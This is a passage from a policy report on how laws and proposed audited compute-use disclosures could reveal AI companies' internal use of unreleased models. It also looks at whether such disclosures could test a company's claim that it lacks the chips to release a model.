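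The public can read the general framework but not the summaries, which the law exempts from public-records requests. A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes the model available to third parties for use. Limited access for a programme like Project Glasswing should therefore trigger this duty, but purely internal use does not, nor does access given mainly for evaluation.

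New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also covers internal use and broadly follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

The EU AI Act is more open to interpretation. Its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the law, adds that the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and the use does not affect people's rights.

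The hard case is a model that a company uses only to help build its next model. The company could call this pre-release research and development. A regulator could reply that the internal model has become essential to a product the company sells. Which view prevails would matter most for the strongest models, because building their successors is one of their main uses.

Under these laws, officials in California and New York may know more about internal models than the public does. But the laws are about safety, and none of the three requires a developer to publish how it divides its chips. The laws can help outsiders check whether a company had safety concerns, but not whether it had enough computing capacity to release a model.

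### Proposals to close the gap

Some writers would require release instead of disclosure. Brinton argues that laboratories should be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research, which would give outsiders access to the same systems. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would similarly require a company to offer a new model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help develop a more capable one. Dario Amodei had suggested a waiting period before such use, initially of 60 to 90 days.

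Such a rule would give developers a strong reason to release their models quickly, and would show whether they could find the chips when they had to. But the developer of a model like Mythos would face a difficult choice between releasing it, perhaps with safeguards, and no longer using it to build its successor. The rule would also need to define public release, or a developer short of chips could comply by selling a handful of requests at an enormous price.

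To enforce a delay on internal use, inspectors would have to account for all of a company's compute and confirm that none of it was running the restricted model. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI development requires checking what companies run internally, because a company could otherwise break the rule on chips that nobody was watching.

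### Audited disclosure of compute

Lifland therefore proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and have outside auditors check the reports. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to slow the development of the most capable AI. The idea has some support inside the industry. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support developing tools for deliberately pacing AI progress.

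Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, worked out the details in November. Each company would keep a database of all the work its chips do. Every entry would give the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time, along with details that depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who is responsible | Other details in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The owner of the job | Code and datasets, and links to jobs or AI agents that it started or that started it |
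| Serving customers | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens, whether the results feed into training, and a transcript if the company keeps one |
| Internal inference | The employee's or system's key | The same details, and links to any AI research jobs that it launched |
| Monitoring for misuse | The owner of the job | Model, tokens, and links to the work being monitored |

The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would then separate capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, from other work. Work that improves both capabilities and safety would count as capabilities research. The company would also estimate how much of its compute was idle, including spare chips, equipment under repair and new racks not yet in use.

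Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the resulting shares every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and estimate the error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as something other than capabilities research, so that readers could judge whether the company had labelled its work honestly. A project's chance of being chosen would be proportional to the compute it used.

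The proposal includes two invented breakdowns of compute use to show what a report might look like. In the first, capabilities research takes about two-thirds and customers about a fifth. In the second, a limit on research has cut its share to 20% and raised the customers' share to 51%. A company under such a limit would find it much harder to argue that it lacked the chips to serve a model.

#### How an auditor would check the figures

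According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm that the company is using the compute the auditor can see as it says it is, and that it isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. Reading the company's own database helps with the first task but not the second, since the auditor can't find a job there that was never recorded.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a method for finding undeclared work on a known group of chips. The operator has to prove, with evidence it cannot alter, that it ran only what it declared. The auditor checks that the evidence is genuine and matches the declarations. The method does not determine whether the declared work complies with any rule, so it would not catch capabilities research that the operator had declared as safety research.

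*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's survey of the field, says that tools of this kind were not ready to use at the end of 2026. Early audits would have to rely more on company records, interviews and inspections.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. Nobody has tried the system, and they write in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that they are "not very confident in any given detail".

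They worry most about two loopholes, outside compute and misclassified research, partly because neither requires anyone to lie openly. A company could do some of its research with another company's model, so that the work never appeared in its own records. Researchers could describe borderline projects as safety work because they knew management wanted a lower figure for capabilities. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might hide work from the executives.

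Dean and Larsen hope legal liability would discourage this. They would first include the reports in the frameworks that SB 53 requires, then move them into financial disclosures or a law with serious penalties. Executives who could be punished for a false report would have a reason to check the figures themselves.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that checking totals, such as the shares of compute used for training and inference, would probably not be enough for an agreement between rival countries. The standard could be lower for testing a company's explanation of a delayed release, because a mistake would have much less serious consequences.

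#### Testing a claim of shortage

Suppose a company says it lacks the capacity to release a very large model, and that it has as much compute as OpenAI was estimated to have at the end of 2025, the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. On the earlier estimates, supporting 100,000 agents at once on the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 52,500 H100 equivalents, or 3% of the company's total. Supporting a million would take 30%.

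If an audited report showed that capabilities research was using 64% of compute, as in the first invented breakdown, the company could have supported 100,000 agents by cutting that share to 61%. Its claim would then mean that it valued the research more than supporting those agents. Supporting a million agents would require cutting research compute nearly in half, so a claim that the company could not offer unlimited access would be much more convincing.

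The company could not sell time on every idle chip, because some would be broken, held in reserve or not yet connected. The idle share in the same breakdown is 7%, or about 122,000 H100 equivalents, which looks like more than enough for 100,000 agents only if all of those chips are counted as usable.

A series of reports would be more useful than a single one because it would show how the amount of compute serving customers changed. Such a series could have helped show whether the chips Anthropic rented in May 2026 led to the higher limits it announced that month. If a company widened access only after its serving compute rose, and did not change its safeguards, a shortage would be a plausible cause of the earlier limits. If it widened access after improving its safeguards, without adding capacity, safety would be the better explanation.

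The figures proposed for publication are not quite enough for this. Percentages are of little use without the company's total compute, and a category such as internal inference could combine an unreleased model with many older ones. The logs would record which model did each job, so an auditor could report one model's compute without publishing the rest.

The expected error is also large compared with the amounts in dispute. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, the error would be about 104,000 H100 equivalents in this example, twice what 100,000 agents would need. An audit of that accuracy could test a claim about general availability, but not a claim that the company could not spare chips for a few hundred organisations.

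Outsiders could not always tell why a company withheld a model, even from accurate figures. A company that withheld it for safety might give the unused chips to its researchers, and its reports could then look the same as those of a company that withheld a model because it wanted the chips for research.

#### Cost and secrecy

Companies could object that such detailed records would be expensive. They already meter most customer use to charge for it, but research jobs are more varied, and people would have to review the difficult cases. A report every two weeks would make this a permanent task.

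Secrecy is probably the more serious objection. The research logs would contain code and datasets, which are among a laboratory's most valuable secrets, and the customer logs would contain private conversations. An auditor with access to several companies' records would be an attractive target for spies. Dean and Larsen reduce the risk by publishing only totals and descriptions of projects outside capabilities research, but the auditor would still need to see much more than the public does.

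Even the totals could help competitors. A sudden rise in research compute might reveal that a company had started a large training run, and a rise in the share used to serve customers might reveal that it was preparing a launch. Publishing the figures several months late would protect those plans, but outsiders would have to wait that long to check a company's explanation for withholding a model. Combining several months into one figure would hide more, and could completely hide a brief shortage like the one that delayed GPT-4.5.
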